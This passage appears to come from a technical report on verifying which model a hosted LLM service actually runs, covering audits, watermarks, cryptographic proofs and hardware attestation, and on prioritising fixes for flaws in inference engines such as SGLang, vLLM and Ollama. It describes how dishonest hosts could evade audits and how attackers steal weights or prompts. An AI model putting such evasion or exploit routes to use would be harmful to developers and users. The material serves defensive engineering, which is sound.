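Karvonen and colleagues found that Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens. It needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy. Neither method requires the host and checker to share the seed for picking tokens, but the host has to modify its engine to record the fingerprints.

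The fingerprints do not show how the host chose the text. A host could write any text, then run the correct model over it and send valid fingerprints. This would save little money, since the host still has to run the full model, but a host that wants to alter answers, for example to insert advertising, could pass the test. Checking the tokens with Token-DiFR as well would close this gap.

### Cryptographic proofs and random audits

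A zero-knowledge proof lets a checker verify an answer without having the weights, which all the methods that use a local copy require. It proves mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing anything about the secret numbers in it. The host first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties the host to one set of weights without disclosing them. The host can then prove that an answer came from those weights.

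Cryptographic proofs that a server ran the right model currently take too long to be practical. One system, zkLLM, takes 986 seconds to prepare commitments and 803 seconds to produce a proof for a single pass through a Llama model with 13 billion parameters. If every token needs its own pass, a 2,000-token answer takes about 23 days for the commitments and more than 18 for the proofs. Another system takes 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. Such systems also need exact, repeatable arithmetic, so they use whole numbers, which GPUs process less efficiently in this kind of work.

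*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed by requiring proofs of only a few answers. An auditor sends requests that look like any customer's, and reveals afterwards which answers the host has to prove. The host cannot change its account of how it produced them, because by then it has already committed to the logits from which it picked every token.

The proof shows how far the committed logits were from those of an ideal version of the model, calculated without rounding and forced to make the same token choices, so it does not have to reproduce the answer exactly. Ordinary rounding keeps these distances small and predictable. Quantization spreads them out, and a different model usually makes them much larger. The method also covers overbilling. Some services charge for hidden reasoning tokens, so a host could bill for tokens the model never produced, and the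 customer could not tell from the visible answer.

Guo and colleagues give an example of how many audits it takes to catch a cheating host. Suppose the host cheats on 10% of requests, and the test detects only 1% of the dishonest answers but never flags an honest one. Each audit then has a 0.1% chance of catching the host. The chance of missing it in *n* audits is 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 3,000 audits, whether the service handles a million requests a day or a billion. Their prototype slows vLLM by about 1%.

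The calculation assumes that a dishonest host cheats on at least 10% of requests, because cheating less often would save it little. This is reasonable for a host that cheats to cut costs. But a host might instead alter answers for one particular customer, and if that customer sent 0.01% of requests, the same test would need about 3 million audits. The design also assumes that the host won't spend extra computing power to deceive the auditor.

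### Watermarks in reasoning summaries

*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check that requires neither the weights nor a proof during the audit. Many services now show a short summary of the model's reasoning next to its answer. The proposed system, SumMark, watermarks that summary with a statistical pattern that readers do not notice.

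The auditor gives each model a secret list of about 30% of the tokens in its vocabulary, limiting the overlap between different models' lists. It then trains an adapter (a small add-on) that makes the model use listed tokens more often in its summaries. To check a summary, the auditor counts the tokens from the claimed model's list and compares the total with the counts in genuine summaries of the same length. If genuine 200-token summaries contain 110 listed tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 8, a 200-token summary with 70 would be five standard deviations below the average.

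The researchers tested SumMark mainly on four models with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, much smaller than the models that large services sell. With the false alarm rate set at 1%, it detected on average 99.9% of substitutions in mathematics, 97.5% in general questions and 100% in programming. Quantization was harder to detect in the smallest model, where SumMark detected a served 8-bit version in only 11% of cases in mathematics and 4% in programming.

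Shuffling sentences or deleting words hardly affected detection, but translating the summary into another language and back lowered it to 79% on average. A host could also try to forge the watermark by training a substitute model on genuine watermarked summaries. In the worst case tested, the auditor accepted 63% of the substitute's summaries.

SumMark assumes that the host will run the auditor's adapters and cannot extract the secret lists. Its biggest weakness is that it checks only the summary, so a host could generate the summary with the advertised model and the answer with a cheaper one, undetected.

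### Who can run each test on a closed model

When the weights are public, anyone with suitable hardware can make a local copy. Customers of a closed model have fewer options.

| Test | What the checker needs | Who can run it on a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Many answers from the host and from a trusted source | Anyone who can query both |
| Rank-based test | A local copy of the model | The developer, or an auditor with access to the weights |
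| Token-DiFR | A local copy, the method for picking tokens and, above temperature zero, the seed | The developer, or an auditor with access to the weights |
| TOPLOC and Activation-DiFR | A local copy and fingerprints from the host | The developer, or an auditor with access to the weights, if the host records fingerprints |
| IMMACULATE | Proofs and commitments from the host | An outside auditor, if the host takes part |
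| SumMark | The secret lists, and a host that runs the adapters | The auditor that made the lists |

A customer who uses a closed model through a partner cloud can compare its answers with those from the developer's own API. The developer can do more because it has the weights and can query the partner cloud as an ordinary customer. A customer of the developer's own API has no second source to compare with. It can watch for changes over time, but this would not reveal a cheaper model that the service had used from the first day. IMMACULATE could help here, but a commitment only fixes which model the developer must use from then on. Someone would still have to confirm that it was the model in the published safety tests.

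### When the host recognises a test

A host that recognised test requests could send them to a correct server and all other requests to one that is cheaper to run. Some tests are easy to recognise. The Kimi tool-call conversations are public, so a host could keep a list of them. Thousands of temperature-zero requests from a new account would also look suspicious, and a host could serve the full model only at temperature zero.

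The checker can make its tests harder for the host to recognize by writing new prompts that resemble customers' requests, using ordinary accounts and temperatures, and spreading the requests over several weeks. Checking answers that the host has already given to real customers is better still, because the host cannot know in advance which answers someone will check. Token-DiFR allows this because the checker needs only the prompt, the answer, the settings and the seed. If the model's weights are open, a customer can run the check itself without showing its prompts to anyone else.

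The checker has to get the answers from the people who received them. If the answers come from the operator's logs, the operator could run the logged prompts through the correct model and hand over those answers instead. Getting answers directly from recipients is hard at the bank in the invented fleet, because the bank also controls its employees' computers.

An auditor needs more requests if the host can recognise some of the audits. In the IMMACULATE example, a host that recognised 90% of the audits and behaved well on those would leave the auditor with a tenth of its useful sample, so the auditor would need about 30,000 requests instead of 3,000. If the host recognised every audit, no number of requests would be enough.

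## Proving what software a remote server is running

Remote attestation uses evidence from a server's hardware to check what software it is running. It doesn't rely on testing the server's answers, because an operator who recognises every test request can pass any such test. The processor signs a report of the software it has loaded, using a key that the operator should not be able to extract, and someone elsewhere checks the report. The developer can then withhold the key that decrypts the model's weights from any server whose report fails the check.

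### From power-on to the key

A server starts in stages: the firmware starts the boot loader, which starts the operating system, which starts the inference engine. In a measured start, each stage hashes the next one before running it and passes the hash to a protected register in the hardware. Software cannot overwrite this register. It can only ask the hardware to combine a new hash with the value already there:

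new value = hash(old value followed by the next stage's hash)

A toy version shows the effect. Instead of using a real hash function, it multiplies the old value by 10, adds the next stage's number and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. The firmware's number is 12, the boot loader's is 45, the operating system's is 30 and the engine's is 61.

| Register after | Approved release | Old engine (58, not 61) | Altered firmware (13, not 12) |
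|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| Boot loader | 68 | 68 | 78 |
| Operating system | 31 | 31 | 34 |
| Engine | 80 | 77 | 13 |

Altered firmware could report false hashes for later stages, but its own hash is already in the register. In the toy version, it could still hide the change by reporting 31 for the engine, which brings the last value back to 80. With a real hash function, nobody can feasibly find such a number.

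The chain must start with something the operator cannot change. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor itself hashes the first software the virtual machine loads. The operator's operating system runs outside the virtual machine and does not have to be on the approved list, because the hardware is supposed to stop it from reading the virtual machine's memory.

The server then has to convince a checker, which is a program that the developer runs on its own machines:

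1. The server asks for the key to the weights, and the checker sends a challenge, a random number that it has never used before.
2. Inside the virtual machine, the server creates a pair of encryption keys, one public and one private. It asks the processor for a report containing the register values, the challenge and the public key.
3. The processor signs the report. A certificate from its maker, such as Intel, shows that the signature comes from a genuine chip.
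4. The checker verifies the certificate, the signature and the challenge, and compares the register values with those of approved releases. It also checks that the processor's own firmware is recent enough and that debugging, which could expose the memory, is off.
5. If everything matches, the checker encrypts the weights key with the server's public key. Only the virtual machine has the private key, so only it can recover the weights key and load the model.

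The challenge stops an operator from replaying a report that the server produced before someone changed its software. The report also needs the public key, because otherwise an operator could pass the challenge to an approved server, return that server's report and receive the weights key on a different machine.

The same exchange can protect prompts, but then the customer has to do the checking or trust whoever does. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* treats protecting users' data and protecting the model as separate aims, and a system can do either or both. Google Cloud describes software for protecting users' data that customers build into their own applications. It connects to an attested server and encrypts each prompt so that only that server can read it. If a router sent the prompt to an unverified machine, that machine could not decrypt it.

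### Adding the GPUs

A confidential virtual machine protects only the processor's memory. If the attestation chain stopped at the processor, the model's weights would go to GPUs whose firmware the operator might have altered.

NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs have their own signing keys. The driver inside the virtual machine sends each GPU a challenge, and the GPU returns a signed report of its firmware and whether its confidential mode is on. The checker compares the report with values from NVIDIA. The virtual machine and the GPU also set up a temporary key to encrypt the data that passes between them. On a server with eight GPUs, all eight have to pass before the checker releases the weights key.

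The GPU's report has to be linked to the processor's report, because the driver that collects the GPU's report could falsify it. The processor's report covers that driver, so the checker needs both.

Dell, which sells servers for Google's on-premises models, claims that models and data stay encrypted from system memory to GPU memory. NVIDIA claims that even the operator of the infrastructure cannot see or alter prompts sent to Gemini on the Blackwell GPUs it sells.

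### An old engine version

Suppose a disk fails in one of the bank's four servers, and a technician restores the server from a year-old backup. The backup contains engine 4.1, but the developer now approves only 4.2. The server starts normally and requests the key. In the toy numbers, its signed report contains 77 instead of 80, so the checker withholds the key. Without it, the server cannot decrypt its complete copy of the weights, so it cannot answer prompts.

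The server also sends a log with the hash of each stage, because an engineer can't tell what went wrong from the number 77 alone. The checker repeats the calculation from the log. If the result is 77, the log matches the signed value, and an engineer can see that only the engine differs. If someone had edited the log to list engine 4.2, the result would be 80, which would not match the signed value. The technician installs 4.2 and restarts the server, which gets a new challenge and then the key.

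The checker refuses a server running 4.1 only if the developer has removed 4.1 from the approved list. If 600 of the 1,000 servers have received 4.2 when someone discovers a serious flaw in 4.1, removing 4.1 at once stops the other 400 at their next check. Leaving it on the list lets those 400 keep running with the flaw, and lets an updated server go back to 4.1 without the checker detecting it. The developer has to decide, preferably before a flaw appears, how serious it must be to justify the interruption.

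### Gemini at connected customer sites

Google uses attestation in this way for Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected, its version for customer sites with an internet link. A deployment is a single Dell server with two Intel processors, two terabytes of memory and eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs, and Google Cloud does not support other configurations. The customer buys and installs this Google-certified machine and gives Google its identification numbers. A Google technician then visits to install the software. The fixed configuration is inconvenient for a customer with different servers, but it probably makes attestation easier because Google has far fewer combinations of hardware and firmware to approve.

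Gemini runs inside confidential virtual machines on this server. Google's documentation describes the attestation as based on Intel SGX, while a Chinese-language post by Google names Intel TDX as the processor protection. The two descriptions are compatible because TDX creates the confidential virtual machines and a small SGX-protected program signs the reports about them. The customer also needs a subscription to an Intel service that supplies the certificates for its chips, and must give Google the access keys.

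Attestation continues after the server starts. The server and Google maintain what the documentation calls a heartbeat, and if it stops for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the virtual machines shut down until it resumes. This lets Google enforce its conditions on a machine it does not own. The heartbeat is less useful to a customer that wants independent evidence about Google's software, because Google does the checking.

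The published terms seem to lag behind the product. The documentation lists one supported model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled 128k. Google Cloud's *Support for Gemini on GDC connected API on Distributed Cloud connected* still describes help during the public preview, which began in September 2025 and is the only entry in the release notes. But in April 2026 Sambi announced a preview of the latest Gemini Flash models for connected customers on Blackwell GPUs, which are newer than the H200. Disconnected customers may be further ahead, as Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud* that Gemini 3.5 Flash is generally available to them. A customer ordering the connected version should ask Google to confirm in writing which model, hardware and heartbeat limit apply.

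### How long a server may run alone

Suppose the bank's internet link fails for 45 minutes. Under a 30-minute limit, a healthy server with approved software keeps answering for the first 30 minutes, then stops until the link returns 15 minutes later. If it then takes ten minutes to restart and load the model, the bank has no service for 25 minutes.

A longer limit would avoid this, but a server cut off from the developer could then run longer. During that time, the developer cannot withdraw its approval of a flawed version or deliver a fix, and someone may have cut the link deliberately to prevent either. The table leaves out restart time.

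| Limit | Stoppage in a 45-minute failure | Stoppage in a 6-hour failure | Longest run without contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 40 minutes | 5 hours 55 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 15 minutes | 5 hours 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 4 hours | None | 2 hours | 4 hours |
| 24 hours | None | None | 24 hours |

The best limit depends on how often links fail and for how long. Suppose each of the invented fleet's 60 connected sites has one 45-minute failure and four 10-minute failures a year. A 30-minute limit stops each site for 15 minutes a year, or 15 hours across all sites. A 5-minute limit stops each site for an hour a year, or 60 hours across all sites, and adds four restarts per site. If the developer would need a day to respond to a flaw, it gains little from the shorter limit.

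A second internet link is often better than a longer limit. If each link is down 0.1% of the time, about nine hours a year, and they fail independently, both are down at once for about 32 seconds a year. But if both use the same cable into the building, damage to that cable can take down both.

Google allows a far longer separation in another product, Google Cloud Dedicated. *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年* (葉, 2026) reports that a local partner can run it for up to 12 months without contact with Google, about 17,500 times the Gemini heartbeat limit, and can block updates. Google plans to offer Gemini there but has given no date, so it is not yet clear whether the model itself would be allowed to run that long. The customers are European organisations worried about foreign control, including the risk of a switch-off from abroad.

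### How disconnected installations manage without the heartbeat

A server with no outside link cannot send Google a regular heartbeat signal. Dave Driggers, chief executive of the hosting company Cirrascale, described what the company's disconnected Gemini servers do instead in an interview for VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026). Each server is a Google-certified Dell machine with eight GPUs, owned by Cirrascale or the customer.

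Driggers claims that the weights exist only in volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. He says that if someone interferes with the confidential computing, the machine shuts down, records a marker and has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. To receive a new version of Gemini, the server connects briefly to Google over a private line. Customers who never allow a connection get a replacement server with the new model, and Cirrascale purges the old one.

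Google can therefore check the server when it loads a model, but apparently not again until the next version. Until then, protection depends on the machine detecting interference and reacting correctly, and nobody outside would notice if it didn't.

If the only copy of the weights is in volatile memory, as Driggers claimed, a power cut deletes the model, and a site that never connects would need a new delivery. If the server can restart by itself, it must have an encrypted copy on disk and some local way to obtain the key. Driggers did not explain which of these happens. The connected version has six drives totaling about 92 terabytes for the confidential virtual machines' data, but Google Cloud does not specify whether this includes weights. An encrypted copy on disk would not be a serious weakness as long as the key was safe, but Driggers's claim would then be true only of the decrypted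 weights. Customers should ask which design the server uses, because that determines how long a power cut would stop the service.

Another option for disconnected sites is for the hardware to seal the weights key, encrypting it so that it can be decrypted only when the registers hold approved values. The server can then restart without outside help. But an old software version can still unseal the key after the developer finds a flaw in that version. An expiry date would help only if the virtual machine had a clock that the operator could not set back.

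A site can also run its own checker. Help Net Security's *Spectro Cloud previews PaletteAI Agent Launchpad for air-gapped AI deployments* (2026) describes a product for AI agents that supports disconnected sites. It uses software from the security company Fortanix to attest the processor, GPU, firmware and BIOS (the firmware that starts the computer). This gives the customer evidence about its own machines, but a developer that distrusts the customer gains little from it unless the developer controls the list of approved versions, for example by signing it.

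Finally, the developer can send a challenge on a portable drive and get a signed report back the same way. If the drive takes four days in each direction, the report shows what the server was running at some point in those eight days. If the developer does this once a quarter, more than 80 days of the quarter are left uncovered. The operator could run different software on those days, but that software could not decrypt the weights if the key is sealed.

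### Public logs of approved software

A matching hash shows that the server runs an approved program, but an outsider may not trust the company that approved it. The company could approve a version that copies one customer's prompts, and every check would still succeed. A public log makes this harder to hide. The company adds the hash of every release to the log, and users' devices send prompts only to servers whose attested software is in it.

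The log must be append-only, meaning the company can add entries but cannot change or remove old ones without leaving evidence. Such logs usually hash the entries in pairs, then hash those results in pairs, until one top hash remains. A change to any entry changes the top hash. A researcher who saved last month's top hash can therefore check that the log has only grown. A device also needs only 20 hashes to confirm that a release is among a million entries, because each round of pairing halves the number of hashes.

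Apple announced this design in 2024 for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too large for its phones and computers. It committed to logging all the software that runs on these servers and to publishing the software images for researchers, who can run a release in a virtual machine on a Mac, send test requests to a demonstration model and look for ways prompts might leak. Apple also published the source code of some security components and offered up to $1 million for the most serious flaws. Most of the software is available only as compiled code, which takes much longer to analyse than source code. Researchers also cannot open a server in Apple's data centre to check that the hardware behaves as Apple describes.

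*Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes a related system from Meta. The phone checks the server's measurements against a ledger that a third party keeps, so Meta alone cannot secretly rewrite the history. Apple designs the chips in its servers, while Meta relies on confidential virtual machines that run on other companies' chips. WhatsApp's users must therefore trust more companies, but Meta would need a chip maker's help, or a flaw in the maker's chips, to forge a report.

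A log of hashes shows when a new version appears but not what it does, so someone has to inspect the software behind each hash. A developer that wants to keep its inference engine secret could show the source code to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement. If the build is reproducible, meaning the same source code always produces the same file, the auditor can compile the code and compare the resulting file's hash with the one in the log.

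The machines that compile the software need protection too. Anthropic's paper lists the build environment among the parts of a confidential system that need their own design principles. An intruder there could add malicious code before the developer calculates the approved hash, and every server in the fleet would then pass attestation with that code installed.

### What a valid report leaves open

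Approved software can still have flaws. Attestation would have passed every server affected by Anthropic's compiler fault, because Anthropic had released the software they were running. The developer also needs probe prompts to find such faults, and it has to withdraw approval from any version it learns has a security flaw.

The attestation report covers only what the start-up chain measures. If the setting that exposed the bank's engine to the whole network is in a file that nobody hashes, the server still gets its key. The safety filter may also run on another machine, which would then need its own attestation.

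Measuring every setting multiplies the number of possible hashes. Ten on/off settings have 1,024 combinations, each with a different hash. The developer can keep the list of approved hashes manageable by fixing the settings that affect security inside the measured software and letting operators change only the others. Alternatively, the server can include its settings separately in the signed report, and the checker can apply a rule to each one.

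Attestation also mainly describes what the server loaded when it started. If an attacker later uses a flaw in the engine to take control of it, the start-up hashes stay the same, and a heartbeat that reports them would continue normally. Regular restarts remove changes that exist only in memory, but the attacker can use the same flaw again until the developer fixes it.

### Physical attacks on the hardware

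All of these checks assume that the processor keeps its signing key secret and its memory protected. Recent research has shown that someone with physical access to the machine can break both protections. *Battering RAM* (De Meulemeester, Oswald and colleagues, 2025) defeated memory protection on Intel processors and attestation on AMD processors, in servers with DDR4 memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2025) used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extend such attacks to the newer DDR5 memory and obtain attestation keys from Intel machines with current security updates.

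Someone with such a key can forge a report that looks genuine. A developer could then release its weights to an unprotected machine, or a customer could send it confidential prompts. Chuang and colleagues also showed that the failure extends to NVIDIA's GPU attestation, because the checker relies on the processor's report to confirm that the GPU is attached to a protected virtual machine. The certified server for connected Gemini uses Intel processors and DDR5 memory, so the result is relevant to it, although the researchers did not attack a Gemini installation.

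Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to prevent physical attacks of this kind, and neither planned a fix. NVIDIA replied that physical security, together with protections such as Intel's, reduces the risk to its GPUs.

These replies are more reassuring for a cloud data centre than for a customer site. In a data centre, the cloud company can restrict and record who touches a server, and customers who rent it remotely normally have no physical access. At the bank, the developer wants to protect the weights from the same organisation that controls access to the server room. VentureBeat claims that even someone who physically possesses a Gemini server cannot access the model, which is a stronger promise than Intel makes for its processors.

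Attestation still makes theft considerably harder. An administrator cannot simply copy the weights file, and an intruder who gets in over the network would need another flaw to reach the weights. An attack on the hardware takes expertise and time alone with the machine. Locks, cameras, tamper-evident seals and unannounced inspections make it harder to get that time. But at a site where the customer controls all of these safeguards, a developer should not install a model whose theft it could not accept.

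## Deciding which security flaws to fix first

An attacker who takes control of the inference engine in a confidential virtual machine can read the model's weights and users' prompts without touching the hardware. The machine's memory is encrypted, but the engine runs inside it and has to decrypt the weights and prompts to use them. An attacker got into a server at the hosting company NEAR AI this way in November 2026, through an SGLang flaw that the company has not identified by number, according to The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026).

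Fixing a flaw usually means replacing the engine or one of its libraries, which takes testing and interrupts service. A developer with 1,000 servers in 85 locations can't fix every flaw everywhere at once, so it has to choose an order.

### What an attacker gains from a model server

The weights are often the most valuable thing on the server. A thief who copies them once can run the model indefinitely without the developer's safety filters, and the developer cannot get them back.

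Prompts can reveal a lot about the people and companies that send them. A flaw in Ollama, CVE-2026-7482 (a CVE number publicly identifies a security flaw), let outsiders read parts of the server's memory. According to The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026), that memory may include other users' conversations, standing instructions and API keys. If programmers have connected a coding tool to the server, the tool's output can leak too.

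Attackers can use credentials to reach other systems, and gateways store many of them. LiteLLM is a free gateway that routes requests to models from about 140 providers and stores the keys for the providers its users choose. A thief can use these keys at the owner's expense. Installing a fixed version of LiteLLM does not disable stolen keys, so TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* passes on advice to replace the keys if an intruder may have had access.

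An attacker who can run code on a server can also alter its answers. The bank's assistant might give the wrong account number for one supplier but answer every other question correctly, and the developer's probe prompts are unlikely to cover that supplier. The attacker could also use the server's connections to reach databases and other machines on the customer's network that outsiders cannot reach directly.

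### A flaw copied from engine to engine

A large model often runs as several programs that send each other data over internal connections. Many engines have sent this data using pickle, a Python format that stores data together with instructions for rebuilding it. The receiving program carries out those instructions, so a malicious message can make it run any code. Pickle is safe only if every sender is trustworthy, but some engines accepted messages from anyone who could reach the connection.

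Oligo Security found this mistake in engines from Meta, NVIDIA and Microsoft, as well as in vLLM and SGLang. Programmers had copied files from one project to another, sometimes line for line, copying the flaw too. Oligo calls the pattern ShadowMQ, after ZeroMQ, the messaging library involved. The Hacker News (2025) traces the pattern to a flaw in Meta's Llama software, CVE-2024-50050, which has two published severity scores, 6.3 and 9.3 out of 10.

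Fixing a flaw in the original project does not fix the copies in other engines, so a developer that learns of a flaw in one engine should search its other engines for the same code. A second engine is useful for checking answers, but it may not be a safe replacement when the first has a security flaw.

### Flaws that ordinary requests can reach

A firewall can block outsiders from an engine's internal connections, but it has to let customers' requests through. The vLLM flaw CVE-2026-22778 was in the code that handles those requests. When vLLM received an invalid image, its error message revealed an address in the server's memory. According to *CVE-2026-22778 Detail* in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), this cut the number of memory layouts an attacker would have to guess from 4 billion to about eight. Combined with a flaw in a video-decoding library, this leak could let the attacker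 run code on the server. The vLLM flaw affected versions from 0.8.3 until 0.14.1, which fixed it.

GitLab scores the flaw 9.8 out of 10 but notes that servers without a video model are unaffected. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates it lower, as "Important", and notes that it depends on the flaw in the video library. For a developer, whether its servers accept video matters more than the score.

In 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz combined three flaws in Triton, NVIDIA's inference engine, in a similar way. An error message revealed the name of a private area of memory, and an outsider could then use the other two flaws to take control of the server. NVIDIA fixed all three in release 25.07.

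Ollama's memory leak was in the code that reads model files, and outsiders could send these files to an exposed server without a password. Version 0.17.1 fixed it. Cyera, which found the flaw, estimates in *Bleeding Llama* (2026) that about 300,000 servers are exposed to the internet. That is well above SentinelLABS's count of exposed hosts, and neither figure shows how many servers ran a vulnerable version.

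### SGLang flaws published without a fix

Researchers normally report a flaw privately and publish it once a fix is ready. This process often failed with SGLang in 2026. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published 14 SGLang flaws between March and July. The table shows the fixes on record by early August.

| Published in 2026 | What an attacker could do | What has to be in use | Fix |
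|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March (3 flaws) | Run code | Image and video generation, a system that splits up the processing of inputs, or a script for studying crashes | Version 0.5.10 |
| 20 April (1 flaw) | Run code through a malicious model file | Reranking, which sorts documents by relevance | Apparently version 0.5.11 |
| 18 May (3 flaws) | Run code or overwrite files | Image and video generation | None |
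| 16 July (1 flaw) | Run code | A backup system for models divided into experts | None at publication |
| 30 July (6 flaws) | Run code, read files and credentials, or copy the weights | Depends on the flaw | None at publication |

At least eight of the 14 flaws involve pickle or a similar format, so the ShadowMQ disclosures of 2025 did not end the problem. SGLang's maintainers have begun replacing pickle with a format that contains only data. In July, however, SGLang still enabled pickle by default for communication between its programs, according to CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026).

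The maintainers received notice of the May flaws on 2 April but had not replied when CERT/CC published *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026). In early August, when the latest release was 0.5.17, Snyk's *sglang@0.5.15* still listed no fixed version for them, so an operator who had installed every update would still have had all three flaws.

The April flaw may have been fixed. CERT/CC received no patch while coordinating the disclosure, but Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* lists only versions before 0.5.11 as affected.

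One of the flaws from 30 July lets an outsider copy all the model's weights if the operator has not set an API key. *CVE-2026-15978* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists versions up to 0.5.15 as affected. A later version may have fixed the flaw, or INCIBE may not have assessed later versions. A developer shouldn't rely on the version number without testing whether an unauthenticated request still works.

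### How soon attackers use a flaw

The best-documented attacks on AI-serving software in 2026 were on LiteLLM. Paganini (2026) reports in *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM* that at the end of April, attackers began using a flaw in how LiteLLM checks keys, days after the flaw became public. In June, attackers were using another LiteLLM flaw, CVE-2026-42271, which let them run commands on the gateway's machine.

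CISA added both flaws to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. It listed the second on 8 June and gave federal agencies until 22 June to deal with it, according to Daily Security Review's *LiteLLM CVE-2026-42271 Added to CISA KEV*. Two weeks is too long a target for a gateway that outsiders can reach, because CISA lists a flaw only after attacks have begun.

ServiceNow, which makes business software, released a patch for its AI Platform on 13 July 2026, and researchers confirmed the first attack on 17 July. In SC Media's *Critical ServiceNow AI flaw exploited days after patch release*, John Strand, who owns a security company, says ServiceNow fixed its own cloud within 24 hours, while many installations on customers' premises take weeks to patch, partly because the supplier has to test a fix in so many different environments.

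A patch can help attackers, because they can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Roman Sannikov, a researcher quoted in the same article, believes attackers now use AI to do this faster. That is plausible, but it is his impression rather than a measured trend.

These cases don't show how long attackers usually take, because flaws that they exploit within four days are more likely to make the news. A day after the vLLM flaw was published, CISA recorded no exploitation but judged that attackers could automate an attack and gain total control of the software, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-22778*. A developer can reasonably plan for attacks within days when a flaw is easy to reach and has serious consequences, even though attackers may never use many such flaws.

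### Four questions about each flaw

1. **Is the flawed component present and in use?** The bills of materials and the inventory show which servers have the component. The developer also has to check which functions are on, since a vLLM server without a video model did not have the February problem. Gateways are easy to miss because other products contain LiteLLM.
2. **Can an attacker reach it?** If the flaw is in an internal connection, this depends on the firewall and on the address where the engine listens. The developer should go by the observed address, which at the bank was not the approved one. If the flaw is in the handling of prompts or images, everyone who is allowed to use the model can reach it. A flaw in the loading of model files can affect even a disconnected site, if someone carries in a malicious file.
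3. **Are attackers using it?** CISA's catalogue can confirm this. A flaw's absence from the catalogue is weak evidence of safety, since nobody may have noticed the attacks.
4. **What could it expose?** A flaw that could reveal weights, prompts or credentials is more urgent than one that can only crash the server. Snyk lists an SGLang flaw of the second kind, which can usually wait for the next scheduled update unless the service is critical.

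The answers usually point to one of these responses:

| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
| The component is absent, or the flawed function is off | Record why the server is unaffected, and update it on the normal schedule |
| An attacker could reach the flaw and obtain data, and a patch exists | Patch at once, starting with the servers that most outsiders can reach |
| There is no patch yet, and users can do without the function | Disable the function |
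| There is no patch yet, users need the function, and the flaw is in an internal connection | Isolate the server so that only approved machines can connect |
| Attackers are using the flaw, and neither disabling nor isolating would stop them | Shut the server down until a patch arrives |

Disabling and isolating also help when a patch exists but will take weeks to reach a customer site. For the flaws of 30 July, CERT/CC recommended keeping SGLang away from untrusted networks, turning off unused functions and switching off the pickle setting. The developer should confirm such changes on the running server and give each one an end date. Otherwise an engineer who later needs a disabled function may turn it back on without knowing why it was off.

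Blocking a known attack is riskier than removing access to the flawed code. The ServiceNow attackers used a different route from the published demonstration, so a filter that matched only the demonstration would not have stopped them.

Operators sometimes need to disable the function that delivers fixes. Researchers at the security company Striga found two flaws in Ollama's updater for Windows, which does not check the signature on an update before installing it. An attacker who could control the updater's downloads could install any program. The flaws were still unpatched when Striga published them, more than 90 days after reporting them, and users were advised to turn off automatic updates. An operator who does so must install other fixes by hand. Poland's CERT lists the affected versions up to 0.17.5 and Striga lists them up to 0.22.0, so it is safer to assume that versions up to 0.22.0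 are affected.

SGLang's code is public, so a developer can write its own patch when none exists. For the reranking flaw, CERT/CC named the replacement component. But a private fix changes the engine's hash, so the developer has to approve the new hash for attestation. It also has to add the fix to every later release until the project adopts it. Switching to another engine takes longer than writing a fix, because the developer would have to test the model's answers again.

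Shutting down is sometimes worth the cost. If a day without the model costs the bank $50,000 and a break-in would cost $20 million, shutting down is cheaper once the chance of a break-in exceeds 0.25% a day. The bank and the developer may disagree about whether to shut down, because the bank bears the cost of the outage while the developer could have its model weights stolen.

### The exposure of the invented fleet

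The developer can measure exposure in server-days, the number of vulnerable servers multiplied by the days they stay vulnerable. Suppose a flaw affects all 1,000 model servers in the invented fleet. The developer patches the cloud servers in 2 days, the connected sites in 14 and the disconnected sites in 45. For simplicity, every server in a group stays vulnerable until the whole group is patched.

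| Location | Servers | Days until patched | Server-days | Share of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud regions | 700 | 2 | 1,400 | 19% |
| Connected customer sites | 240 | 14 | 3,360 | 45% |
| Disconnected customer sites | 60 | 45 | 2,700 | 36% |
| Total | 1,000 | | 7,460 | 100% |

The 30% of servers outside the cloud account for 81% of the exposure. Patching the cloud in one day instead of two would cut exposure by 700 server-days, while patching the connected sites in seven days instead of 14 would cut it by 1,680. If attacks began on day 4, as they did with ServiceNow, the cloud servers would already be patched. The customer sites would still face 4,860 server-days of exposure, split almost evenly between connected and disconnected sites.

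The total also depends on when the developer starts counting. According to Indusface's *Bleeding Llama (CVE-2026-7482)*, Ollama shared a fix with the researcher on 25 February 2026, but the flaw had no CVE number until 28 April. Many scanning tools look for CVE numbers, so they had nothing to match for those 62 days. If the invented fleet had run Ollama and its developer had waited for the number, the delay alone would have come to 62,000 server-days, more than eight times the total in the table. Developers therefore need to read release notes and code changes as well as lists of CVEs.

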